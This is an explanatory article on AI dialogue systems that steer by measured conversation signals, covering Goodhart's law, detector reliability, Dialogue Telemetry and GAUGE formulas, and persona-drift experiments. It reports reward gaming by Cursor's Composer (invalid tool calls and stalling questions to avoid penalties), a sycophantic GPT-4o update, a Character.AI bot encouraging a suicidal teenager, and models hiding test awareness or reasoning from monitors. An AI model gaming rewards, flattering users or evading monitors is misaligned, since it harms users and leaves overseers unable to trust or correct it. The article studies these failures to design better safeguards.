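# Steering AI Conversations by Monitored Signals: Feedback Loops, Gaming and Safeguards

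## What it means to steer a conversation by its measured state

A state-steered dialogue system is an AI chatbot or voice assistant that measures a conversation while it runs and changes its behaviour in response. It may measure whether the user seems distressed or confused, whether the conversation has stalled, or whether the model has drifted from its usual character. An ordinary chatbot writes a complete reply with no information about how the user is receiving it. Designers add measurement to supply that information, which creates a feedback loop. A wrong reading can lead to a reply that makes the next reading worse. Once someone tries to improve a score, it may also rise without any change in what it was meant to measure.

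Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain the difference between a standard deviation and a standard error. She says its long answer makes no sense, gets a second long answer, and complains that the chatbot is repeating itself. A separate classifier gives that last message a frustration score of 0.8 out of 1. Under the designer's rule, any score above 0.7 adds a hidden instruction to acknowledge the difficulty and use short sentences, so the chatbot's next reply opens with an apology and a small worked example.

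The score is the measure, and it stands in for an observed state, "user frustrated". The rule turns the score into a decision. The added instruction is the intervention. Other systems may instead switch models, as ChatGPT does when it routes a sensitive message to a different one, or edit the model's internal activity. The goal is what the designer cares about but cannot measure directly, in this case that the student learns the difference between the two terms. No part of the loop checks this, so the score would fall if she calmed down, even if she still confused them.

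*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a working system that does this inside a single reply. A webcam feeds a neural network that scores seven basic emotions in the user's face, and a second step converts the scores into probabilities for four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. A blink can throw the reading off, so Aura smooths it over time and keeps a running estimate of the user's state. It uses that estimate to pick one of five styles or none. The style meant for frustration, "de-escalate", uses supportive phrasing. Each style is a small set of extra weights that Aura swaps into the language model Llama-3 at the next sentence boundary, in under ten milliseconds.

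Twenty people used Aura, plain Llama-3 and GPT-4o to learn to distinguish commonly confused concepts. They rated their gain in understanding higher with Aura than with plain Llama-3 (0.59 against 0.41 on a normalized scale) and spent less time in conversation (73 seconds against 100). Their quiz scores hardly differed: 89.3 percent with Aura, 89.8 with Llama-3 and 90.4 with GPT-4o. With all three scores near 90 percent, the quiz had little room to show a benefit, so it remains unclear whether people learned more with Aura or only felt that they had. The study also didn't include a version that triggered the same styles at random moments, so some of the gain may come from plainer writing rather than the webcam. Aura's policy gains reward for the "engaged" state and loses reward for the other three, regardless of quiz answers.

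The first link, from the user's state to the measure, is also weak. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested detectors on real ChatGPT dialogues against the users' own reports and found that a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction to some extent. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), seven of eight voice models detected strong acted anger, but none reported a mildly frustrated tone unless the words also expressed frustration. The mildly frustrated voices were synthetic, so real speakers may be easier or harder to read.

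### The conversation loop and the training loop

The student's exchange forms a conversation loop, in which a reading leads to an intervention, the student reacts, and the system takes another reading. Each cycle takes seconds or minutes, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. In the slower training loop, a company gathers readings from many conversations and uses them to retrain the model or retune the rule.

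Retraining a model on users' responses need not be very slow. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Software converts users' responses to the model's work into rewards, and Cursor adjusts the weights accordingly. It can test and release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up, and this rate fell by 3.13 percent in a comparison of versions.

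Who can adapt to the measure depends on the loop. Within a conversation, it is mostly the user. If she notices that angry messages get better answers, she has a reason to write them. The model can respond only to its context, which includes any hidden instructions and the whole exchange so far. Across conversations, users carry over habits and share tips. In the training loop, the model itself adapts, because whatever raised the score becomes more likely in the next version. The company also adapts when it moves a threshold, drops an inconvenient metric or picks the version with the best figures.

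The separation is less clear in practice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a deployed model can change the environment that supplies its data, and that this feedback may occur across retraining cycles or, if the model learns continually, within a single training phase. When Composer gets a new version every five hours, someone who works with it all day may use two or three versions during one project, and her reactions to the morning's version help shape the one she uses in the evening.

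### Goodhart's law

This adaptation matters because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart coined it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published his paper the following year. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks wanted to control inflation in the early 1970s, and each tended to target the measure of the money supply that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation, and had not expected anyone to use it seriously.

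The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gives the more familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A university under audit can find out what the auditors count and adjust its behaviour to suit, as the user and the model can when a conversation is monitored. Goodhart also observes that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim success. A product team with a falling frustration score has much the same incentive.

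### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together. It describes a regulator (in a dialogue system, the designer) who cannot act on the goal directly and so accepts only states of the world in which the measure passes some threshold.

The regressional variant needs nothing more than noise. Suppose a company tries out many hidden instructions and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction score. The winner probably is better than average, but it probably also had the luck to meet users in a good mood. To see how much luck, write the measure as M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is noise independent of it. Let both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The expected goal at a reading m is then

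E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

When the goal and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a reading 2 units above average implies an expected goal only 1 unit above average, and the other unit is attributed to noise. If both variances equal 1, the goal is below average in about one in thirteen such readings. If the noise has three times the goal's variance, the fraction drops to a quarter, and the same reading implies an expected goal half a unit above average.

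This arithmetic can also make a useless intervention look useful. Suppose a frustration score of 2 triggers an apology, the noise is independent at each turn, and the apology has no effect. The next score will average 1, and anyone comparing scores before and after would conclude that apologising halves frustration.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, considers the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule supplies the discount. A higher reading still implies a higher expected value for the goal, so the designer can keep choosing the top scorer and expect less of it than its score suggests. But to apply the discount she has to know how large the noise is, which requires another source of information about the goal.

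The effect also depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the noise is normal. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, the reading and the goal become negatively correlated among the top readings. A frustration detector might make such an error by giving its highest score of the day to a user in good spirits who pastes in a furious customer's letter and asks for help writing a polite answer.

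*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional variant does not seem to be covered by Goodhart's original law. That seems historically right, because the monetary relationships Goodhart described broke down, whereas here the relationship between measure and goal has not changed. A builder still needs the calculation because it applies from the first day, before any user or model has adapted.

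In the extremal variant, the relationship held over the ordinary range of readings and fails outside it. Fewer complaints probably do mean more satisfied users, up to a point, but as complaints are pushed towards zero, the users who stay silent include people who have given up. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that when an interaction ran into friction, some users corrected the model or restated the request, while others changed the subject or abandoned the conversation. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a university course where students could use an AI assistant. In 37 of 140 pairings of a student with an assignment, there was no recorded use of the assistant. Nobody could tell from the assistant's logs which students were managing alone and which were stuck and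 never asked, though the two groups need opposite responses. Only the separate record of which code the students had run could help to tell them apart. Warmth may have a similar limit, beyond which it becomes flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

A causal failure occurs when an action changes the measure without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length does not improve quality. Similarly, a bad explanation caused both the student's frustration and her failure to understand, but an apology addresses only the frustration. Once the chatbot apologises at every sign of annoyance, a user's calm becomes weaker evidence that the explanation was good.

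The adversarial variant requires another party whose aims differ from the designer's. For example, a customer tells a support chatbot that he is furious because furious customers reach a human sooner. A model can learn to do something similar through training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The customer's claim and Composer's behaviour are both examples of gaming, which means improving the measure without advancing the goal, whether or not anyone intends it.

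Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about this. They argue that real users are hard to fool, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report, and that if the reward captures what users want, optimising it must yield a better model. The argument depends on that condition, and both loopholes existed because the reward did not meet it. In the second case, Cursor noticed only because it was monitoring the model's behaviour as well as its reward.

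Manheim and Garrabrant stress that how far any of the four goes depends on how strongly the measure is optimised. One threshold and a handful of styles put little pressure on the measure compared with retraining several times a day. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, and they call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They have in mind far stronger pressure than a rule about apologies could exert, but that point is also hard to find in advance for a training loop like Cursor's.

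### What "optional" can mean

A designer who takes these failures seriously may want to make steering optional, a word that covers several different arrangements.

A system can measure the state of a conversation without acting on it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported on leaked code from Anthropic's coding assistant, which flags profanity and phrases such as "so frustrating" by simple pattern matching. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the code, said that the flag does not change the model's replies and only shows whether frustration is rising or falling across releases. That keeps the measure out of the feedback loop within a conversation, but it may still enter a slower loop across releases if the company starts using it to choose between them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in the same article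 that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product.

The system can also propose an intervention and act only after a person approves it. That person may be the user, who is offered a simpler explanation, or an employee, such as a supervisor on a support line. Because approval takes time, nobody could review a change that Aura makes between two sentences. The arrangement suits slower steps, such as handing the conversation to a human or revising the rule itself.

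A third possibility is to steer conversations only for users who opt in, but it then matters what they have agreed to. Aura's participants had consented in writing and knew about the sensing, yet none reported noticing a change of style in the middle of a reply. Schuchert and Holz attribute this to the system's stability. It also means that people can agree to steering and be unable to tell when it is happening. Users who opt in may also differ from those who decline, so we would learn little about the effects of steering by comparing the two groups.

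Finally, the system can be always on, with no setting to turn it off. This reaches users who would never look for a setting, including some in the worst state, but users who object can avoid it only by leaving the product. A product can also combine these arrangements. For example, it might adjust its tone only on request but respond to signs of danger in every conversation.

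## Choosing a measure and testing it before anything depends on it

The designer of a steering system first has to choose a signal to measure, such as patterns in the user's text, a model's judgement of how the user feels, the course of the conversation (how often a question comes back, how far the topic moves) or the activity inside the model that writes the replies. All of these have faults that a designer can find without a live conversation, by running a detector several times on the same message or working through its formula by hand.

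### Patterns in the text

The profanity flag in Claude Code is a very simple measure. It always gives the same result for the same message, it takes almost no computation, and a developer can read the whole rule. But it responds only to the listed words and phrases, so it misses a frustrated user who writes "this is the third time I've asked" and flags one who swears out of delight.

A model's replies can also do harm without containing any word that a filter would look for. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) discuss the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. When he hinted at ending his life, the chatbot, playing a romantic character, answered with affectionate encouragement. Park and colleagues tested two classifiers for abusive language on dialogues in which the harm depends on context.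 They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful dialogue above a randomly chosen safe one. HateBERT scored 0.51, where random guessing would score 0.5. ToxicBERT scored 0.34, which means that it tended to rate the safe dialogues as more toxic.

### Inferred user states

A designer can give a language model the transcript or audio of a conversation and ask for a numerical score of how irritated, engaged or confused the user is. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) tested whether models give the same score when they repeat the task. They split 15 call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score every segment four times under identical conditions, on 213 metrics in all.

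Their reliability coefficient compares two kinds of variation. Call B the variation between segments and W the variation between runs on the same segment, which can only be noise. With k runs, the coefficients are

single reading: (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

average of k readings: (B − W) / B

If W is a tenth of B and there are four runs, a single reading scores 0.69 and the four-run average scores 0.90. Krzemińska and colleagues call scores of 0.9 or above excellent, so averaging alone can lift a metric from moderate to excellent.

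Only 31 of the 213 metrics had excellent consistency on all three models in single readings, but 89 did when readings were averaged. Counts and lengths were consistent, while readings of emotion did badly. Among metrics concerned with the user's feelings, only 3 of 60 were excellent on Gemini 2.0 and 4 of 63 on Gemini 2.5. The newer Gemini was more consistent on some kinds of metric and less consistent on others. The average for metrics that detect when to change strategy, such as stagnation, rose from 0.57 to 0.99, while the average for metrics of a user's lasting preferences fell from 0.98 to 0.85.

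Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that a metric with unstable single readings is unfit for real-time adaptation, even if its averages are stable enough for studying conversations afterwards. That seems right for a system that acts on a single reading. Requiring excellence on three models is a harsh standard, though, since most products use one, and on Gemini 2.5 alone 126 metrics passed. A builder could also average four parallel readings of each message, at four times the price, but this would not make different models agree. Of the 89 metrics that were stable after averaging, only 19 gave nearly the same values on every pair of models, so a threshold of 0.7 set on one model may mean something quite different after an upgrade.

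A repeatable measure can also be inaccurate. For example, a classifier may mistake the anger in a pasted customer letter for the user's own mood all four times. Repeated errors like this count as signal in the reliability coefficient, so the coefficient gives at best an upper limit on the share of a reading's variance that comes from the goal, which the discount formula given earlier uses.

### The shape of the exchange

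Another approach sets aside most of what people say and tracks how the meaning shifts as the conversation goes on. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The conversation can then be treated as a path from one embedding to the next, and one can measure how far the path strays or how often it doubles back.

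In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) built such a measure, called TRACE. They used about 2,100 conversations between paid participants and an AI assistant, each rated from one to five for satisfaction. From each conversation they computed features of its path and timing, such as the similarity between the model's own replies, the drift away from the user's stated goal and the gaps between turns. They then trained a statistical model to predict satisfaction from these features alone. Given two conversations with different ratings, it picked the better-rated one 68.20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model that read the full transcript was right 70.04 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two models disagreed on 38.7 percent of the pairs, and combining them raised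 accuracy to 80.17 percent, so each evidently picks up something that the other misses.

The path works better in some kinds of conversation than in others. In brainstorming it scored 74.4 percent against the transcript reader's 67.5, but in accessibility support it scored 70.6 against 75.1, perhaps because users there are more explicit about whether they are satisfied. What a feature indicates also depends on the task. Drifting from the original goal goes with dissatisfaction in troubleshooting but indicates little in brainstorming, so a single drift threshold across a whole product would interrupt some people who are happily exploring.

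Accuracy varied a good deal between users, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. TRACE also uses the number of turns and the distance between the last turn and the goal, which nobody knows until the conversation is over, and the user has to write the goal down. It therefore compares finished conversations, and the accuracy of a version for live use would have to be measured separately. Gooding and Grefenstette present TRACE as a reward signal, but they tested only whether it predicts ratings of existing conversations and did not train a model on it.

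### Dialogue Telemetry

*Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) presents a measure that does work turn by turn. It suits interviews that must cover a known list of topics, such as a rescue coordinator's questions to someone whose friend has gone missing on a hike. After each answer, it produces one number per topic showing how much remains to be learned, and one number showing whether the questioning has stalled.

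The first is the Progress Estimator:

PE = [α × ρ × (1 − v) + (1 − α) × ψ] × w × g

Here v is the completeness of the information on the topic, from 0 to 1, as judged by a person, a classifier or a language model. ρ is the estimated chance that another question will bring something new, calculated as (n + 1) / (m + 2), where m is the number of questions asked so far on this topic and n is the number that helped. ψ is high for topics with few answers. To calculate it, the system adds up the embeddings of all answers on a topic, divides the length of that total by the length of the longest total for any topic, and subtracts the result from 1. The weight w reflects the topic's importance (0.9 for location, 0.5 for weather), g can hold a topic back until its prerequisites are met, and α sets the balance between the two terms in the bracket.

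In a second version, which Panagopoulos and colleagues used in their experiments, an entropy in bits replaces 1 − v:

H(v) = −v × log₂ v − (1 − v) × log₂(1 − v)

This treats v as the probability that the topic is resolved. When the system has no information about the hiker's health, v is 0, meaning the topic is certainly unresolved. Entropy measures uncertainty, so H(0) = 0. Oddly, the information term is therefore zero for an untouched topic and largest for a half-finished one, and only ψ keeps the untouched topic on the list.

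The other number is the Stalling Index. It looks at the last W turns, with W = 3. Let r be the largest number of times that any one topic came up in that window, and let "gain" be the rise in v from the latest question on a topic. Then

D = 1 − min(1, λ × gain)

repetition part = (r − 1) / W × D

similarity part = (1 + cos) / 2 × D

SI = β × repetition part + (1 − β) × similarity part

The cosine, cos, compares the topic's running total of embeddings with its value at the previous question on that topic, and is close to 1 when the new answer changes little. The similarity part averages over all topics that came up at least twice in the window, and is zero if no topic did. The factor D switches the alarm off when the answers are useful. Panagopoulos and colleagues set λ to 5, so any gain of 0.2 or more reduces D to zero, and they flag a stall when SI exceeds 0.20.

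In their example, the interviewer asks about location twice within three turns, the cosine is 0.9, and the second question yields a gain of 0.02. D is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9. The repetition part is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30 and the similarity part is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The index is 0.58 with β at 0.5, their setting for embeddings from a transformer model, and 0.63 with β at 0.4, their setting for synthetic embeddings. Both values are well over the threshold.

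Changing the inputs shows which of them matter. If the second answer has nothing in common with the first, the cosine is still 0.71, because the system compares running totals and both totals include the first answer. The index drops only from 0.58 to 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.20 the similarity of the answers hardly affects the alarm, which depends almost entirely on repetition and low gain.

### The simulated rescue interviews

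Panagopoulos and colleagues tested both numbers on simulated interviews about a missing hiker. The interviews covered eight topics, and a language model had written the witness's answers in advance. They first scored two scripts of 20 turns each. In the efficient script, the index never crossed the threshold, and the topics ended between 0.75 and 0.90 complete. In the other, the interviewer kept returning to the trailhead and later to the hiker's diabetes. The first location question added 0.70 to that topic's completeness, and the next five added 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0. The index flagged both episodes, and by the end completeness was only 0.30 for the hiker's companions and 0.40 for the weather.

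Detecting two out of two stalls with no false alarms is weak evidence for the index, because the script counted the interview as stalled wherever consecutive questions on one topic gained 0.05 or less, which is very nearly what the index computes. The result confirms that the formula works as designed. A stricter check would compare the index with stalls marked by experienced interviewers. In the efficient script, the interviewer asks the same opening question at turns 2 and 17 and gets the same answer word for word, but the index could not register this lapse because the turns are too far apart for its window of three.

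Panagopoulos and colleagues also report an average index of 0.25 to 0.45 during the stalls, which doesn't quite match their printed formulas. Under those formulas, the fourth location question in a row should score above 0.7, even if its answer had nothing in common with the earlier ones. The gap presumably comes from extra scaling factors in their implementation, so anyone who codes the index from the formulas will have to set a new threshold.

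In a second experiment, an agent learned by reinforcement learning which topic to ask about and how. It had at most 25 turns, lost a little reward for each question, and earned a bonus for bringing all eight topics to 0.8. One version of the agent saw only the completeness scores and the clock. Another also saw the telemetry and lost reward in proportion to the Stalling Index, and a third saw the telemetry but lost no reward for stalling. All three trained in one setting where stalling only wasted turns and in another where the interview ended as soon as the index reached 0.10, a crude stand-in for a witness who loses patience. The table gives the average number of topics completed at the end of training, over 25 runs.

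| Agent | Stalling wastes turns | Stalling ends the interview |
|---|---|---|
| No telemetry | 1.88 | 3.24 |
| Telemetry and stalling penalty | 6.60 | 7.16 |
| Telemetry, no penalty | 8.00 | 2.44 |

The penalty did harm when stalling only wasted turns. The agent without it completed every topic and ended with the same very low stalling score, 0.001, as the penalized agent. Panagopoulos and colleagues think the penalty made the agent explore too cautiously. This is plausible, since a good follow-up question looks repetitive until it is answered.

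Where stalling ended the interview, the penalty was essential, and showing the agent the index without it did not help at all. They infer that an agent needs the explicit penalty to learn to avoid the cut-off. The reward may have made things worse, because each question lowered it but being cut off did not. An agent that seldom earned the bonus therefore lost least by ending the interview quickly.

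The second setting favours the index, because the index determined when the witness gave up. A builder can still conclude from the two results that the system can be shown the reading freely, but that the reading should be penalised only if what it measures does real harm. It is not yet known whether real witnesses tire when the index rises.

### Looking for the cheapest way to satisfy the measure

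Suppose an interviewer asks about location, then medical needs, then the weather, and then starts again from location. Each topic comes up once in any three consecutive turns, so r = 1 and the repetition part is (1 − 1) / 3 = 0. The similarity part is also 0 because no topic repeats within those turns. The Stalling Index is therefore zero, however little the witness says and however alike the answers are. The interviewer can repeat this cycle for all 25 turns, learn nothing, and score at least as well as the efficient script.

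Panagopoulos and colleagues do limit the index to stalling within a single topic, but people can easily miss that limit when a dashboard labels the number "stalling". Widening the window helps only partly. A window of four catches a cycle of three topics but misses a cycle of four, and with eight topics it would take a window of nine to catch every cycle. It would be simpler to add a second alarm that goes off when the total gain across all topics over the last several turns is close to zero.

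The Progress Estimator doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the interviewer asks about each of the eight topics once and gets "I don't know" every time. Each v is still 0, so the entropy is 0. Each topic has one answer, and the embeddings all have the same length, so ψ is practically 0 too. The estimate of what is left to learn is therefore almost zero for every topic, and the Stalling Index is also zero. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that a system may stop when both numbers are low. Stopping may well be right when a witness knows nothing, but nobody could tell that interview from a finished one using these two numbers alone.

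The same exercise works for any measure. Before connecting the measure to anything, the designer works out the easiest behaviour that would satisfy it, scripts that behaviour and checks the reading. For the student's frustration score, the easiest behaviour is to apologise warmly and explain nothing. For TRACE, it may be to vary the wording. Users were less satisfied when a model's replies were more alike, so a model that reworded each failure would probably score better while failing just as often. With Dialogue Telemetry, the script can also target whatever assigns v, for instance by asking a question that draws a long, specific but useless answer. The designer also needs to script what users could do to manipulate the measure, which for the profanity flag is typing one swear word.

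If the lazy script scores as well as a good conversation, the designer should repair the measure or pair it with another on which the script scores poorly. The loophole may do little damage in a display that a supervisor glances at, but it is much more serious if the measure is later used as a training reward, because training pushes the model towards behaviour that exploits it.

### Readings of the model's internal activity

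A designer who runs the model herself can also read what happens inside it while it writes. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the model's internal activity. GAUGE, the system that Park and colleagues propose, instead uses the model's output probabilities for possible next words, including words it never writes.

GAUGE starts from a fixed list of emotional words. At each step of a reply it takes the log-probability of every word on the list, and it averages these over the whole reply into a vector z. From dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful, it has already learned a vector of weights h that points towards the harmful ones. It then computes two scores:

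Negative Risk Shift = cos(h, z)

Absolute Risk Potential = Σ hᵢ × Z(zᵢ) / Σ hᵢ

The first formula measures how closely the reply's emotional profile lines up with the harmful direction. In the second, Z(zᵢ) is the number of standard deviations a word's value lies above or below its usual level, so the score measures how intense the reply is, even if its direction has hardly changed. This monitoring adds only 2 to 3 percent to the running time. The second formula's weights need checking before use because they can be positive or negative, and if they nearly cancel out, dividing by their sum will give ordinary replies extreme scores.

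GAUGE's best AUROC was 0.67, a modest improvement on the 0.59 scored by Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. Park and colleagues also report that only 6 percent of 299 requests unsuitable for children got past GAUGE, while 97 percent got past Llama Guard. However, a system could do well on that test by blocking everything, and the figure doesn't show how many harmless requests GAUGE would have blocked. They acknowledge that a reply like "I understand why you feel hopeless" may count as risky because of its vocabulary. A system that steered by this score could therefore learn to avoid the words a distressed person needs to hear. GAUGE's fixed word list also leaves out slang and emojis, which is a significant gap in a tool intended for children.

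Other methods try to put the model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the activity into a short text, and the other reconstructs the snapshot from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the pairs they tested recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance. They used the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

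This training rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not for being true, and the descriptions do contain falsehoods. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They could not look up what the model actually believed, so they tested the readings indirectly. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, the readings of test awareness went down, as they should. Builders can use the same check for any state that nobody can observe directly, by changing the conversation in a way that should change the state and checking whether the reading changes too.

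By the end of 2026, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are used to catch misbehaviour by the model, and they may not detect a user's frustration any better. The case for using them anyway is that the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less to find in the text. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are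 poorly understood.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 message in 200 comes from a user in serious distress. The detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent (it flags 90 percent of those messages) and a specificity of 95 percent (it leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged).

Take 20,000 messages. A hundred of them come from distressed users, and the detector flags 90. The other 19,900 do not, but it flags 5 percent of these as well, which makes 995. Of 1,085 alarms, 90 are right, or about 8 percent. In general,

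share of alarms that are right = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

where p is the frequency of the state. For half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.5 percent. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would barely help, because nearly all the errors come from the large group of users who are fine.

A detector like GAUGE would do much worse. If its scores for safe and harmful dialogues were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.67 would let it catch only about 15 percent of harmful dialogues at 95 percent specificity. If 1 dialogue in 200 were harmful, about 1.5 percent of its alarms would be correct. This high share of false alarms tends not to show up in published test results, because the test sets contain far more of the rare state than real traffic does.

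False alarms also accumulate within a conversation. If each message carries an independent 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a contented user has a 64 percent chance of setting off at least one in 20 messages. A designer might therefore wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent and the distress lasted for both messages, 62 percent of the double alarms would be right, but the detector would miss 19 percent of distressed users instead of 10 percent. Errors in one conversation are seldom independent, though, because a user who writes in clipped sentences or is drafting a sad short story will set off the detector repeatedly for the same wrong reason.

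So the designer needs to know how often the state occurs among her own users, which no benchmark can tell her. She can estimate this by having people label a random sample of real messages, including ones the detector didn't flag. If the state occurs in 1 in 200 messages, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five cases, enough to show that it is rare but far too few to measure the detector's sensitivity. Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what an alarm sets off. Using a slightly gentler tone with eleven people who didn't need it does little harm, but eleven unnecessary transfers to a crisis line would soon overwhelm the people who answer it.

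## Choosing when, how and how strongly to intervene

Once the designer trusts a reading enough to use it, she has to decide when, how and how strongly the system should intervene. The system can act on a fixed schedule or only when the reading crosses a threshold. It can give the model a general reminder or correct the specific problem. It can intervene by adding an instruction, editing the model's internal activity or switching models. In several of the experiments below, an elaborate system did little better than a simple one, so it matters what each system was compared with.

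### Schedule or trigger

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that intervening when something is wrong works better than intervening every few turns regardless. The models in the study played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Over a long conversation, such models drift out of the role, and the symptoms fade from their writing.

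The experiment consisted of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 by the student and 14 by the friend. Four models played the student (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B), at two levels of ADHD and under six conditions, with 25 repeats of each combination. At checkpoints after every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms from an ADHD questionnaire. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, so the total could run from 0 to 54.

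One of the six conditions had no intervention. Two repeated the full description of the role, and two gave a two-sentence reminder to stick to it. In each pair, one condition intervened on a schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. The other could intervene after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 if the total had moved at least about 4.3 points from its value at checkpoint 1 (about one standard deviation of the control group's scores at that checkpoint). The sixth condition used the same trigger, but a separate monitor model was given a table of the 18 symptoms with their target and current ratings and wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to change. Each intervention was visible to the student for only one reply.

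| Condition | Median number of interventions | Mean score, first checkpoint | Mean score, last checkpoint | Drift slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, scheduled | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, triggered | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, scheduled | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
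| Monitor-written instruction, triggered | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares the rate of decline from checkpoint 2 onwards, which was 2.39 points per checkpoint without intervention. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that triggered timing beat a schedule. They estimate that triggered timing slowed the decline by 0.11 points per checkpoint more than a schedule did, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. The triggered versions also intervened more often than the scheduled ones, which might explain even this small difference.

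The trigger probably failed to help because the role fades so steadily. The score soon passes the threshold and stays beyond it, so the trigger fires at nearly every opportunity and works like a more frequent schedule. Leins and colleagues add that a trigger has to wait until the damage is large enough to detect, while a schedule can act earlier. They limit their conclusion to the trigger they tested. A trigger should help more with rare, sudden states such as serious distress, where a schedule would interrupt almost everyone unnecessarily.

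The scheduled versions also had a weakness, because a correction visible for only one reply seems to wear off quickly. The score fell by about five points over stretches with no new prompt and hardly changed over stretches with one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the stretches without a prompt include the early decline before any intervention. Using five scheduled interventions instead of three helped only slightly.

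Drift can also be present from early in a session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly of programmers working with coding agents. They copied a session partway through, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the measurement could not affect the session. In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant manner on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with filler text of the same length. Across all the sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. A trigger that compares each reading with an early one could miss such a shift entirely, because the early reading would already include it. The size of the shift is uncertain, however, because judges from five model families disagreed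 even on whether the average was positive or negative.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off without intervention, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. Designers would therefore benefit from plotting the drift in their own unsteered conversations before choosing a timing rule.

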